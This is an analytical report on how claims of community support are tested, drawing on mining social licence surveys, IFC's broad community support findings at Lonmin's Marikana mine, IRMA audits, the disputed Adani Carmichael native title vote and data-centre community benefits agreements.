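This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, and older guidance still gives that date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it shortly before then. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 26. For high-risk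 AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Once the duty applies, a dated notice will be evidence that workers knew about a system before the employer used it, but it will not record what they thought of it.

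## How mining tests for community support: surveys, lenders' rules and the Lonmin case

French courts can establish whether an employer consulted its staff, but a consultation does not show whether the staff approved. Mining companies have faced the question of approval for about thirty years, because hostile neighbours can stop a mine that has all its legal permits. Researchers survey people who live near mines, some lenders must satisfy themselves before investing that a community supports the project, and auditors check the company's evidence afterwards.

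### Where "social licence" came from

Most accounts credit the phrase "social licence to operate" to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, who used it in March 1997. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found that it was already in use. A doctoral thesis examined in November 1995 used it in passing about colleges, and in August 1996 the managing director of National Australia Bank said that banks had only a tenuous hold on their social licence. None of these early users presented the phrase as new, and few explained it. When the forestry company MacMillan Bloedel took it up, staff looked for a definition, found none and "made one up", as one of them told a newspaper in 1998.

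Companies could therefore say they had a social licence before anyone had settled what counted as one. In December 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, used the term to mean broad community consent, while admitting that BHP had made a mistake on the Ok Tedi river system in Papua New Guinea. The people living where the mine's sediment was worst had taken their grievances to court. Ellis said BHP had talked to them but "hadn't listened to them carefully enough". A record of BHP's meetings would have shown that the company had contact with these people, but not whether they consented.

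The meaning of "social licence" is still unsettled. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 works, each with its own account of the idea, and found no agreement on what a social licence is or what it takes to get one. Writers also disagree about whose acceptance a project needs, how much consensus is enough, and how to weigh one group's support against another's opposition. So when someone says a project "has a social licence", a checker has to ask which definition they are using.

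### Levels of acceptance

Two mining industry consultants, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, made the best-known attempt to define the idea more exactly. In 2011 they replaced the yes-or-no licence with four levels and named the quality a company needs to move from each level to the next.

| Level | How people regard the project | What the company needs to reach the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | They reject it. | Legitimacy: it respects the community's laws, customs and ways of deciding. |
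| Acceptance | They put up with it. | Credibility: people believe what it tells them, often after a formal negotiation over who will do what. |
| Approval | They are in favour of it. | Trust: people are willing to depend on it and risk being let down. |
| Psychological identification | They see its success as partly their own. | (This is the highest level.) |

An endorsement claim requires support at the third level or higher. A lack of protest around a mine, or of complaints about the hospital's note-taking software, is evidence of the second level at most.

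People in one place can also hold different levels of support. A shopkeeper may identify with a mine that brings customers while a farmer downstream rejects it. Stuart and colleagues note that almost every project has many groups around it with different expectations, which is why researchers now doubt that one "community" can grant a single licence.

### How surveys measure it

In 2014 Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang, of the Australian science agency CSIRO, published a model of how acceptance of a mine comes about. It uses residents' answers on five matters besides acceptance itself:

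- how much contact they have with the company;
- how good that contact is;
- whether they think the company makes decisions fairly and gives them a say ("procedural fairness");
- how the mine has affected the area;
- whether they trust the company.

The model gives trust the central place. Contact and fair procedure affect acceptance only by changing trust, while the mine's impacts can affect it directly too. Leaving out the constants and the error terms, the model amounts to two equations:

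trust = a₁ × amount of contact + a₂ × quality of contact + a₃ × fairness + a₄ × impacts

acceptance = b × trust + c × impacts

Researchers estimate the letters from the survey answers. The effect of fairness on acceptance is a₃ × b. In a made-up example, if a one-point rise in fairness goes with a 0.5-point rise in trust, and a one-point rise in trust with a 0.6-point rise in acceptance, then a one-point rise in fairness goes with a 0.3-point rise in acceptance.

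*On granting a social license to operate* (Kleene, 2020), a master's thesis, repeated Moffat and Zhang's study in Portugal. It reports that in the original study, fairness, the amount of contact and the mine's impacts each had a significant effect on trust, which in turn affected acceptance. The impacts seemed to matter little once trust was taken into account. Kleene criticises Moffat and Zhang for measuring impacts on a single scale from bad to good. Someone who welcomes better roads but resents higher house prices cannot answer accurately on such a scale.

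The Portuguese study used answers that a consultancy project had collected in 2017 from 403 people living near a mine in the south of the country. They lived up to 45 km from the mine, and 17.5 km on average. They rated their approval of it in one question, from "not at all" to "very much". Kleene measured good and bad impacts separately, and divided trust into belief in the company's integrity and belief in its competence. The original pattern appeared again, and good impacts influenced acceptance more than bad ones did.

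This is useful support for the model, but it has three weaknesses worth checking for in any such survey. The surveyors chose villages partly for convenience, so the results cannot be generalized to the whole population with a known margin of error. Answers to the fairness questions were also not very consistent with one another. Their reliability score was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want about 0.7, and this matters because fairness is a main part of the model. Finally, each person answered only once, so the survey cannot separate the effect in the model from the possibility that people describe a mine's procedures as fair because they already like the mine.

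*Exploring the effect of procedural fairness on the social license to operate* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies published between 2008 and 2022 and also found that fair procedure significantly increased acceptance of mines and other resource projects. The effect differed between developed and developing countries, so a result from Australia may not hold in South Africa. A national survey by CSIRO (2024) found that Australians' trust in mining was strongly linked to procedural fairness, and that 61% agreed that mining harms the environment. National surveys like this measure the industry's reputation but are weak evidence about any one mine, because most respondents do not live near it.

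Fair procedure and frequent contact make acceptance more likely, but a company could easily misuse this research by citing either as proof of endorsement. A company that has held forty public meetings still has to ask people whether they support the project.

Averages can also hide opposition. If a survey finds a mean approval of 6 out of 10, every resident may have answered 6, or 60% may have answered 10 and the other 40%, perhaps those in the villages nearest the waste dam, may have answered 0. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs the spread of the answers, broken down by place and by group.

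### The critics' case and the reply to it

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, argue that the term "social licence" serves the industry. They trace its rise to a 2002 report on mining and sustainable development, which said that people distrusted the industry and opposition groups threatened it. They see social licence as the industry's response to that opposition and a way to keep mining viable. If they are right, a company that "manages its social licence" is managing a risk to itself, and local people's objections matter to it mainly because they could cause delay.

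Stuart and colleagues describe how some companies make a licence easier to claim by treating only local issues as relevant, marginalising dissent and ignoring the possibility that people might withdraw their acceptance. Whether a company has a licence then depends less on what people think than on whether they can stop the work. A poor or divided community may reject a mine but have no effect on it, and the company would still have its licence under a definition that counts only disruption.

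Those who measure social licence accept part of this. In *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*, Boutilier says that writers on the subject "repeatedly talk past one another" because they imagine different power relations between the company and the people around it. Boutilier proposes sorting cases by those relations to separate places where a company needs acceptance from places where it does not, and to show when people are using the term to justify a policy they already favour. Vanclay grants that companies sometimes misuse the idea, but thinks it can still strengthen communities and prompt project staff to consider local views. Stuart and colleagues add that a clearer account of how acceptance forms would make unfounded claims harder to sustain.

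The reply works for surveys whose published results show who answered and how much they disagreed. It is much weaker when a company commissions a survey, keeps the data private and announces a licence. Even a good survey doesn't answer the critics' point about power, because it records what people think without giving them any means to refuse.

### The lender's finding of broad community support

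The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. Under its 2006 sustainability policy, IFC had to assure itself that a project had "broad community support" before investing, if the project was likely to do significant harm to communities. The policy describes this support as a collection of expressions of support from affected communities, given by individuals or their recognised representatives, and says it can exist even if some individuals or groups object.

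This definition allows many kinds of evidence, such as letters from chiefs, council resolutions, minutes of meetings or signed agreements. It sets no minimum percentage of support and requires no vote. IFC's staff review the company's records of its engagement with the community, make their own inquiries, and judge in each case whether support is broad.

IFC's Office of the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) can review that judgement. People affected by a project may complain to CAO, which can help the two sides negotiate or examine whether IFC followed its own rules. CAO starts an examination by appraising whether the case merits an investigation. These examinations cover IFC's conduct, not the company's. CAO can find that IFC had too little basis for its decision, but it does not poll the community to find out whether the decision was right.

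IFC seldom reports a positive finding. In a letter to IFC, *Incorporation of a new Broad Community Support requirement* (2026), the campaign group Inclusive Development International reported its count of the high-risk projects that IFC had disclosed between January 2012 and October 2025.

| What IFC reported | Projects | Share of 172 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad community support exists | 31 | 18% |
| Still assessing it | 17 | 10% |
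| The test does not apply | 124 | 72% |

These figures do not quite prove the group's claim that IFC does not follow its own policy, because a high-risk project may have few neighbours, in which case the test would rightly not apply. But IFC did not explain any of the 124 exemptions, and the group says they include mining and farming projects that almost certainly affect communities. Some of the 17 projects still under assessment were already finished.

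The three rows add up to 172, so IFC reported no project in which it had looked for support and found it missing. It may have turned such projects away before disclosing them, but an outsider can't tell. Without published failures, a pass is weak evidence of community support.

### Consent on paper

Indigenous peoples have a stronger standard, called free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Under FPIC, they agree to or refuse a project before it starts, without pressure and with full information. Owen and Kemp (2014) point out that FPIC originated outside the mining industry and is tied to individual and collective human rights. Unlike social licence, which began as a description of what companies need, FPIC is a claim about what people are owed, whether or not they can disrupt a mine.

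In 2006 IFC required only "free, prior and informed consultation" (FPIC), which gave communities no power to refuse a project. In 2012 it began requiring "free, prior and informed consent" (also FPIC) in certain cases, such as projects on land that Indigenous peoples traditionally own or customarily use. In those cases, the company must document a process that it and the community both accepted, and evidence that their negotiations ended in agreement. The agreement need not be unanimous.

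A checker can therefore ask for the written negotiation process and the agreement, and should check the dates of both. If the company wrote down the process only after the negotiations, the community may never have accepted it. Consent was prior if the agreement was made before work began. It is harder to tell from documents whether consent was free and informed. The best signs are a record of who advised the community and who paid the advisers, and a draft that changed in response to objections. Even complete documents may not show who had the right to agree, which was the central issue in the Indigenous vote on Australia's Carmichael coal mine.

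### Lonmin's platinum mine

Lonmin mined platinum around Marikana, north-west of Johannesburg. IFC's relationship with the company began in 2006. In 2007, after finding that the project had broad community support, IFC approved a package of investment and advice. According to CAO's *Appraisal Report*, the package included a large local economic development programme for the roughly 350,000 people who lived on and around Lonmin's main operations.

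The size of that population makes the finding hard to check. If all 350,000 counted as affected, more than 175,000 would have had to express support to make a majority certain, although a random survey of far fewer could have given a good estimate. IFC's rules required neither and could be satisfied by a collection of favourable statements from leaders and meetings.

On 16 August 2012 South African police shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana. The strike was over pay and took place five years after IFC's decision, so it does not show that the community had opposed the mine in 2007, but it did draw attention to how people there lived. The official inquiry into the killings found that Lonmin had built three of the 5,500 houses it had committed to build for its workers under its Social and Labour Plan, which South African law requires of mining companies.

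In 2015 a women's group from Marikana, Sikhala Sonke, complained to CAO with help from the Centre for Applied Legal Studies. Wits University's *World Bank to investigate complaint on Lonmin's social and environmental impacts* lists housing, water, sanitation and pollution among the women's concerns about Nkaneng, an informal settlement near the mine. In their complaint, the women also disputed that the project had broad community support, according to CAO's *Compliance Appraisal Report* (2017).

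In its July 2015 reply, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *So. Africa* (2015), Lonmin accepted that its social performance had "not always been what was hoped", but blamed over-ambitious plans and denied breaking any rules. If residents backed the mine in 2007 partly because they expected houses, they backed a project that Lonmin now said had been unrealistic. Informed support requires accurate information about what will happen, which the people of Marikana did not have.

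The complaint alone could not disprove IFC's finding, because IFC's definition allows for objectors. One women's group may have spoken for most of Nkaneng or for a small part of it. To settle the matter, someone would have had to check whether the evidence IFC collected in 2007 included people from settlements like Nkaneng.

CAO completed its investigation in June 2023. According to CAO's *South Africa*, IFC had failed to meet its own environmental and social requirements both when it reviewed Lonmin before investing and when it supervised the company afterwards. CAO singled out IFC's failure to treat implementation of the Social and Labour Plan as a matter of compliance. The failure in the pre-investment review bears on community support because that is the stage at which IFC has to satisfy itself that support exists. An outsider therefore has good reason not to rely on the 2007 finding.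 But the investigation does not establish that most residents opposed the mine, and after 16 years nobody could have gone back to ask them what they had thought.

In a progress report, IFC (2025) stresses how little anyone could still do. Its loan was never paid out and lapsed in 2010, it sold the last of its shares in 2015, and the mining company Sibanye-Stillwater bought Lonmin in 2019. IFC also says that CAO had no further contact with the complainants after starting its investigation in 2017. That criticism is fair if the aim was to learn what the community thought, but it matters less for whether IFC had followed its rules, which CAO could judge from IFC's files.

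The complainants waited eight years for an answer, and by then the lender had left and its client no longer existed. IFC welcomed CAO's recommendations for its future work, but the case mainly shows that a finding of community support does not protect the community if nobody reviews it until the project has changed hands.

### What IRMA's auditors must see

The Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA) certifies individual mines against a voluntary standard, using auditors from outside the mining company. The chapter on community support in the standard's 2018 edition is more specific than IFC's policy. A company opening a new mine must show that it obtained broad community support and is maintaining it. The support must have emerged through local democratic processes or governance, or through another method the company and the community agreed on, such as a referendum.

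The auditor then applies four tests to that process:

1. It took place after the company had consulted people about the mine's likely harms and benefits.
2. It was transparent.
3. It was free from coercion and manipulation.
4. Everyone who might be affected, including women and marginalised groups, had a chance to contribute before the decision.

These tests cover most of what an endorsement claim needs. They address information, timing, pressure and who took part, and they require the community to make a decision, whereas IFC accepts a collection of opinions. A company deploying AI could apply them almost unchanged. The hospital with the note-taking software would have to explain the planned job cuts first, agree with its staff on how they would decide, and include the typists.

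The requirement is looser for existing mines, which must show that they have earned support and are keeping it, but not that a past decision met the four tests. This is a sensible concession to mines that opened decades ago, but it means that "IRMA found community support" can describe evidence of very different strength. IRMA also awards several levels of achievement, and a mine can reach the lower ones without fully meeting every requirement. Anyone relying on an audit should therefore read the score and the auditor's reasons for this chapter as well as the overall result.

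An audit also depends on whom the auditors meet. The Bench Marks Foundation, a South African organisation that monitors mining companies, complained about an IRMA audit carried out in 2023. In its reply, the audit firm ERM (2025) conceded that some communities had not known about its advance notice and so had not taken part. It said it had since improved its outreach to people with limited literacy or no internet access, for example by using radio and working through groups that know the communities.

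This is selection bias in the audit itself. People who cannot read a notice, or never see it, may well be poorer and live in worse conditions than those who come to meet the auditor. Without them, the auditor may confirm a company's account of local support by talking to the same people the company did. ERM deserves some credit for recording the failure, which an outsider could not have detected from the audit result alone.

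### IFC's 2026 revision

IFC is rewriting its sustainability rules, including the Performance Standards, which set out what its clients must do. In April 2026 it announced it was developing a separate standard on stakeholder engagement. The outcome matters beyond IFC because more than 150 banks, export credit agencies and other organisations have adopted the Performance Standards or committed to applying them, according to Inclusive Development International.

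Broad community support does not appear in the existing Performance Standards. It is a duty of IFC's alone, so a mining company has no obligation to obtain support, and IFC has to find out whether it exists. Inclusive Development International wants the client to be responsible for securing it. In January 2026 the group and more than 30 other organisations made detailed recommendations, and its letter of 15 May set out how the new duty would work:

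1. The community gets independent legal and technical help to study the land, the likely effects and the possible designs.
2. The company and the community negotiate over the design, ways to avoid or reduce harm, and a package of benefits.
3. They sign an agreement that the community can enforce.
4. IFC bases its own finding of support on that agreement, before it pays out any money.
5. The loan contract obliges the company to keep its promises, so that support has a chance of lasting.

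For Indigenous peoples the process would have to end in FPIC.

According to the group, IFC said at a consultation in April that the campaigners had misunderstood the present rule, which binds only IFC, and that more openness and guidance about its findings would address their concerns. The group replied that it understood the rule and objected to the rule itself.

IFC's remedy, publishing the evidence for each finding and the reason for each exemption, would let outsiders assess the 31 positive findings and question the 124 exemptions, but the community would still have no part in the decision. The campaigners' version would produce a document that both sides sign. A community could block IFC's money by refusing to sign, though the mine could still go ahead if the company found another lender. The company would also have a strong interest in finding someone willing to sign. An agreement proves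 that the signatories agreed, but they may have done so for the benefits it gave them rather than because they supported the mine. The same problem arises with the contracts between American towns and data-centre developers.

The group also argues that support saves money. Its letter cites a Harvard study that put the cost of a stopped mine at up to $20 million a week, and an Inter-American Development Bank study in which conflict delayed 81% of 200 infrastructure projects. The researchers in both studies had picked projects already in conflict, so their figures show how expensive a conflict is but not how often a project without community support runs into one. Where people are too weak to disrupt a mine, as the critics of social licence pointed out, a company may save nothing by winning them over, so the case for requiring their support cannot rest on cost alone.

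Under the proposal, IFC's influence depends on timing, since a lender has the most power before it pays out a loan. The Lonmin case supports the emphasis on early proof, but it also shows a gap in the fifth step. Promises written into a loan contract would have had little force at Marikana, because IFC never paid out the loan and its remaining influence over the company came from shares that it could sell.

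## The Carmichael coal mine: a 294 to 1 vote and the dispute over who could vote

On 16 April 2016 members of the Wangan and Jagalingou people met in Maryborough, Queensland, and voted 294 to 1 for an agreement that let the Indian company Adani build the Carmichael coal mine on land they claim. Jeyakumar Janakaraj, who ran Adani's Australian mining business, said "the entire community supports the project", according to NDTV's *Australia Mining Project Gets Traditional Owner's Nod*. Opponents within the group called the meeting a sham and challenged the agreement in court. They lost twice, but neither ruling decided whether most of the group wanted the mine.

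### What the law required

Native title means rights in land that Indigenous Australians hold under their traditional laws and customs and that Australian law recognises. In 2004 the Wangan and Jagalingou applied for recognition of their title to about 30,000 square kilometres of Queensland. No court had decided the claim when Adani sought their agreement.

A developer in that position can negotiate an Indigenous land use agreement, a contract in which the people who hold or claim native title consent to a project, usually in return for benefits. Adani's agreement covered the mine and a railway, and would end native title on up to 2,750 hectares. The Federal Court of Australia's *Kemppi v Adani Mining Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018) sets out the three steps by which such an agreement takes full effect under the Native Title Act.

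1. **Authorisation.** The people who hold or may hold native title approve the agreement. If the claim group's traditions require a particular way of making such decisions, they must use it. Otherwise the claim group chooses a method, such as a majority vote.
2. **Certification.** The region's representative body, an organisation that helps native title claimants, may certify the agreement if it holds two opinions. One is that there were "all reasonable efforts" to identify everyone who holds or may hold native title in the area. The other is that the people identified authorised the agreement.
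3. **Registration.** An official, the Native Title Registrar, gives public notice and allows three months for objections. The Registrar must then register a certified agreement unless an objector shows that it did not meet the requirements for certification.

Once registered, the agreement binds everyone who holds native title in the area, including people who voted against it or did not vote. These provisions set no minimum turnout.

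### The meeting

The group had already voted not to authorise a deal with Adani at a meeting in Rockhampton on 4 October 2014. Adrian Burragubba, a leading opponent, told NDTV that the Wangan and Jagalingou had rejected Adani three times, and that the claim group had met in March 2016 and said no again. The court's judgment confirms the 2014 result and mentions a claim group meeting on 19 March 2016, but does not record what the group decided there about the mine.

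Adani advertised the April meeting in seven newspapers and posted a notice to everyone on the mailing list of the representative body, Queensland South Native Title Services (QSNTS). Janakaraj said the community had organised the meeting, which is partly true. Twelve people, known as "the applicant", ran the native title claim for the group, and a quorum of them had approved the final terms and the draft resolutions. But Adani also approved the travel arrangements and the estimated cost before the contractor, a heritage consultancy called ARCHAEO, paid anyone.

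ARCHAEO hired buses from the towns of Cherbourg and Woorabinda and booked flights for people who lived further away. People who found their own accommodation got A$110 a night, and the dinner allowance was A$44.75. ARCHAEO proposed to pay half of each person's allowance in advance and the rest in cash on the day. These sums look like expenses rather than payment for a vote, and without them many people could not have come. But Adani had an interest in the result, and approving the transport budget gave it some influence over who could attend.

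QSNTS staff checked attendance. Andrew Fahey, an anthropologist who had worked on the claim for over four years, compared the list of people who had registered in advance with QSNTS's family trees and contact records. He asked members of the applicant about names he could not find. On the day, staff sat at a long desk with a folder for each of the 14 ancestors from whom the group traces descent. Another 56 or 57 people arrived unregistered, and staff looked them up in the family trees or asked members of the applicant to vouch for them. Only people with green or red wristbands could vote. Staff gave green wristbands to people registered as Wangan and Jagalingou, and a red one to a woman who claimed native title in the area on another basis.

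By the time registration closed, 341 people had the right to vote. Each had a folder containing the agenda, the resolutions and a booklet about the agreement. Lawyers for the applicant gave advice. Those present agreed to vote by a show of hands. When the facilitator, Darryl Pearce, invited speeches for and against the agreement, nobody spoke. The count was 294 in favour, one against and three abstentions, so it does not include 43 of the registered voters.

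### The opponents' case

Five of the applicant's 12 members opposed the deal and refused to sign it: Burragubba, Delia Kemppi, Lester Barnard, Lyndell Turbane and Linda Bobongie. At least four of them chose not to attend the meeting. Burragubba said they had already made clear that it was "not a legitimate meeting of the claim group".

Their main complaint was about the people who did attend. Witnesses said the meeting was about twice the size of any earlier one and that they had never seen most of the attendees at a Wangan and Jagalingou meeting before. One described several buses full of people from Cherbourg. Others said staff at the desk had not asked for identification. The opponents named people from more than a dozen families who, they said, belonged to other Indigenous peoples.

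This dispute arose from a disagreement about what makes someone Wangan and Jagalingou. Fahey treated membership as a matter of descent. The opponents argued that a member must also identify with the group and be accepted by its other members. At claim group meetings in 2014 and 2015, attendees had voted on whether they properly represented the group, which gave anyone a chance to object. There was no such vote at the April 2016 meeting, although Pearce explained who could take part and most people agreed aloud.

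The opponents cited a calculation by a Mr Esposito, who compared attendance lists and concluded that 208 people, or 60.64% of those at the April meeting, had no record of attending an earlier one. The figure is unreliable. Esposito had mistaken a list drawn from QSNTS's database for the database itself, and he admitted several errors in court. His percentage also implies a total of 343 people, but QSNTS had registered 341. Even a correct figure would have shown only that these people were new to the meetings, and someone can belong to a group for life without attending one. Belonging to another people did not prove that someone was outside the group either, because Burragubba and Turbane were themselves members of other native title claim groups.

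Adani replied that the meeting had been "properly convened" and "independently-chaired", and had followed the statutory process. The courts later accepted that the certification was lawful, but an independent chair can make a vote fair only to the people who attend.

### The 2018 judgment

Kemppi and the four others did not ask the court to find out how many Wangan and Jagalingou people supported the mine. They asked it to declare QSNTS's certificate void, in order to undo the registration that relied on it. They had three grounds:

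- QSNTS had acted unreasonably, because no reasonable body would have certified a vote in which so many unfamiliar people took part after so little checking.
- Kevin Smith, the chief executive who signed the certificate, had failed to consider the group's own rules of membership and how many outsiders had voted.
- The application for registration did not fully describe the land on which native title would end.

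Justice Reeves rejected all three. The first two failed because he read the words "hold or may hold native title" to include people outside the claim group. The claim group chooses the method of decision, but anyone who may hold native title in the area can take part. The agreement will bind all of them, so the law is mainly meant to prevent the organisers from missing someone. Reeves said the search should cast "the widest possible net". Nobody had come forward to say they had been missed, and he described the opponents' real complaint as being that the efforts to find people were "too successful".

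This reading made most of the opponents' evidence irrelevant. Smith did not have to decide whether each voter was Wangan and Jagalingou, so proof that some voters were not would not have invalidated his certificate. Reeves added that Fahey's checks would in any case have been more than adequate to show that those attending might hold native title.

The judge also examined Smith's reasons, which cited QSNTS's research into the group's family history, the newspaper notices and the letters to people on its database. A challenger had to show that Smith's opinion lacked an "evident and intelligible justification", and these inquiries supplied one. The test is deliberately hard to meet because courts are reluctant to replace an official body's opinion with their own.

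On the third ground, Reeves held that the application had to show only the boundaries within which native title could end. The agreement let Adani decide the exact places later, up to 2,750 hectares. That was enough for registration, but people voted without knowing exactly which land they would give up. Kemppi's lawyers argued that voters needed to know which culturally important sites the surrender would affect. This argument failed under the regulations, but it is a reasonable point about informed consent.

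### The 2019 appeal

Shortly before the appeal, the opponents tried to add an argument that only QSNTS's board, not its chief executive, could issue a certificate. A ruling in another case had raised the issue three days earlier. In *Kemppi v Adani Mining Pty Ltd* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the issue was of public importance but refused to hear the argument because the opponents had accepted Smith's authority at the trial.

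The appeal failed on 12 July 2019. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Kemppi v Adani Mining Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2019), Acting Chief Justice Rares and Justice Robertson agreed with Reeves that QSNTS had to form an opinion about reasonable efforts and did not need proof of each voter's membership. They also thought Smith could rely on the seven members of the applicant who had accepted the people at the meeting as relatives or members of the group.

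That was legally sufficient, but it is weaker as evidence of who belonged. The same seven people had signed the agreement on the day of the vote. The five who opposed the deal might have challenged a doubtful voter, but they were not at the desk. By staying away, the opponents gave up both their votes and their chance to check the roll. QSNTS's staff and family trees provided a separate check, though a less complete one than both factions could have carried out together.

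Another reason the two judges dismissed the appeal was that a flaw in QSNTS's certificate could no longer undo the registration. The opponents had also taken their objections to the Registrar, whose delegate considered their material and registered the agreement in December 2017, so the registration now rested on her decision. But she had not found that the group approved of the mine. The law required her to register the agreement unless the objectors satisfied her that the requirements for certification had not been met, and they failed to do so.

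### Lawful certification and actual approval

After the appeal, Mining Weekly's *Adani wins native title battle* reported Adani's claims that the court action came from "a very small minority" and that most of the Wangan and Jagalingou supported the mine. The court had found that QSNTS was entitled to its opinion and that the registration stood, but it had not found either of the things Adani claimed. Green Left's *Traditional Owners vow to continue fight against Adani* reported that the opponents' organisation said the ruling confirmed the Act's "near enough is good enough" approach. That description is harsh, because the law has to let people make binding agreements before anyone has proved who holds the land, but it is correct that the law does not require an exact roll of voters.

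An agreement's legal validity can change without any change in support for it. In February 2017, the Federal Court held in *McGlade* that every member of an applicant had to sign an agreement of this type. Only seven of the 12 members had signed Adani's. In June, Parliament reversed the effect of that decision by making a majority of signatures enough. Both changes came within five months, without a new vote by the Wangan and Jagalingou.

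It is also unclear how free people felt to refuse. Queensland had granted the mining leases shortly before the vote, and Burragubba had earlier called on the state to rule out compulsory acquisition of the land. Someone who expected the mine to go ahead regardless could sensibly have voted yes to secure the benefits, but that vote would hardly be free in the sense that FPIC requires.

### Why 294 to 1 is weak evidence

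A vote of 294 to 1 shows near-unanimous support only among the people who took part. Suppose that 700 nurses can vote on their hospital's note-taking software, and that 300 want it and 400 do not. If all the opponents boycott the ballot because they regard it as rigged, the result is 300 to 0. If some of them had voted, the result would have been closer, even though the nurses' opinions were the same.

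Boycotts therefore differ from ordinary low turnout. Members who ignore a union ballot may be busy or indifferent, so their absence is weak evidence of their views. When opponents have announced that they will stay away, the absent voters would probably have voted no more often than yes, although some will have been ill, far away or uninterested.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows the turnout, because no complete roll of eligible voters existed. A list of claimants that QSNTS drew from its database in September 2016 had 278 names, fewer than had registered for the meeting in April. By the formula for missing answers, the 294 votes prove majority support only if fewer than 588 people were entitled to vote.

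Without the disputed voters, the vote would still have been nearly unanimous. Even if all 208 people on Esposito's list voted yes and none had the right to vote, the result would be 86 to 1, because most of the organised opposition was absent. But with far fewer voters, it would be a much weaker basis for claims about the whole community.

The strongest evidence for Adani is the number of supporters. One of the opponents' witnesses thought the claim group meeting of June 2015 was large, with about 180 people. If nearly all of the 294 were entitled to vote, considerably more people backed the mine in 2016 than attended that meeting. The voters also included descendants of 12 of the group's 14 founding ancestors, so support was not confined to one or two families. The opponents had public notice and could have come to vote no. If a faction could cancel a vote by refusing to attend, it could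 block any decision the group tried to make.

These are good reasons for the law to accept the result. They support a statement that 294 of the 341 people registered at a lawful meeting voted for the agreement, after an earlier meeting had declined to authorise one and while five of the claim's 12 representatives opposed it. The phrase "the entire community" goes further than these reasons support, and Janakaraj himself acknowledged on the day of the vote that some minority groups remained. Adani's later claim of majority support may be true, but testing it would require a roll that both factions accepted and a secret ballot in which both took part.

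## Data centres in Lancaster and Saline: what a signed community agreement proves

Adani obtained the Wangan and Jagalingou's consent through a contract that promised them benefits. American data-centre developers now make similar contracts, called community benefits agreements (CBAs), with the places where they build. A signed contract has a date, named parties and exact terms, so it is better evidence than a company's announcement. But people sign contracts for many reasons besides approval. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials signed one weeks after voting against the project.

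### How a community benefits agreement works

Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) describes a CBA as a binding contract in which a developer promises specified benefits and the community side agrees to support the project or not oppose it. The benefits are usually money, but they can include local hiring, noise limits or a guarantee of nearby house prices.

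A local government or local groups can sign for the community. A council has an elected mandate, while a group can speak only for its members, and only if they authorised it to. Some states, such as Texas, restrict when local governments may use these contracts, and groups can sometimes sign where a council cannot.

A group that signs a community agreement may have to drop a lawsuit, promise not to start one, or write to the state's permitting authorities in favour of the project. Such a letter can mislead a regulator, because a letter required by contract is not independent evidence of support. Anyone who receives letters like this should ask whether the senders have an agreement with the developer.

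Daniel Metzger, a legal expert at Columbia, says in *Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) that anti-bribery laws make it hard for local governments to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for approving a project. They can more safely negotiate benefits tied to harm the project may cause, such as money for the fire service. Besides approving the project, councils often give up tax revenue or the power to apply new planning rules to the site.

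### Atlantic Yards: eight signatures in Brooklyn

An earlier dispute shows why it matters who signs. In June 2005 the developer Forest City Ratner signed a community benefits agreement (CBA) with eight community organisations over Atlantic Yards, its plan for a basketball arena and high-rise housing in Brooklyn. The signatories included ACORN, which campaigned for affordable housing; BUILD, a job-training group; and an association of minority contractors. Other local groups opposed the project and did not sign.

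Forest City funded BUILD, which had formed after the developer announced its plans. In 2008 Forest City also gave and lent ACORN a total of $1.5 million. Some funding is to be expected, since a developer that promises job training has to pay someone to provide it. The money for ACORN came three years after the signing, so it doesn't show that Forest City bought ACORN's signature. But a group that relies on a developer for its budget cannot easily criticise that developer, so its later statements of support are weaker evidence.

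The contract proved that eight organisations had agreed to its terms. Showing that Brooklyn residents supported the arena would have required knowing how many members each organisation had and whether those members had voted. The funding at least became public, unlike that of some coalitions that campaign on AI.

### Lancaster: the terms

Lancaster, a city in Pennsylvania, has what Columbia Law School believes is the first community benefits agreement written specifically for data centres. The developer, Chirisa Technology Parks, plans three buildings on two sites, the East and West campuses. The November 2025 draft, City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), names the city and three companies that own the land as parties. The agreement would last 20 years. No residents' group is a party, and a clause allows only the parties to enforce the agreement.

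The total payment appears to be $20 million, with $10 million for a local charity, the Lancaster County Community Foundation, and $10 million for a city fund for clean energy and sustainable development. The total is usually given as $20.25 million because $250,000 for planning how to spend the foundation's share is added on top. But the draft counts the $250,000 towards the foundation's $10 million, and the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* calls it a partial payment of the first contribution. Except for the $250,000, the owners owe nothing until they have their final permits and a construction loan and have started building.

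The water limit is clear and easy to check. Each campus may use at most 20,000 gallons of city water a day, about as much as 65 American households. The city says the previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day.

The clean-energy promise is weaker than it looks. All electricity must be "Derived from Clean Energy Sources", but the owners can meet this requirement by buying renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States while the buildings draw ordinary power from the grid. An owner can also settle the obligation for each building before it opens by showing a contract for at least ten years of supply.

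| Clean share under the ten-year contract | One-off payment for each East building | One-off payment for the West building |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| At least 80% | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| At least 60% | $5 million | $10 million |

An owner that meets one of these levels has no further clean-energy liability for that building during the 20-year agreement, even if the supply contract ends after ten years. Otherwise, the owner must stay at 100% clean energy throughout the agreement or face enforcement by the city.

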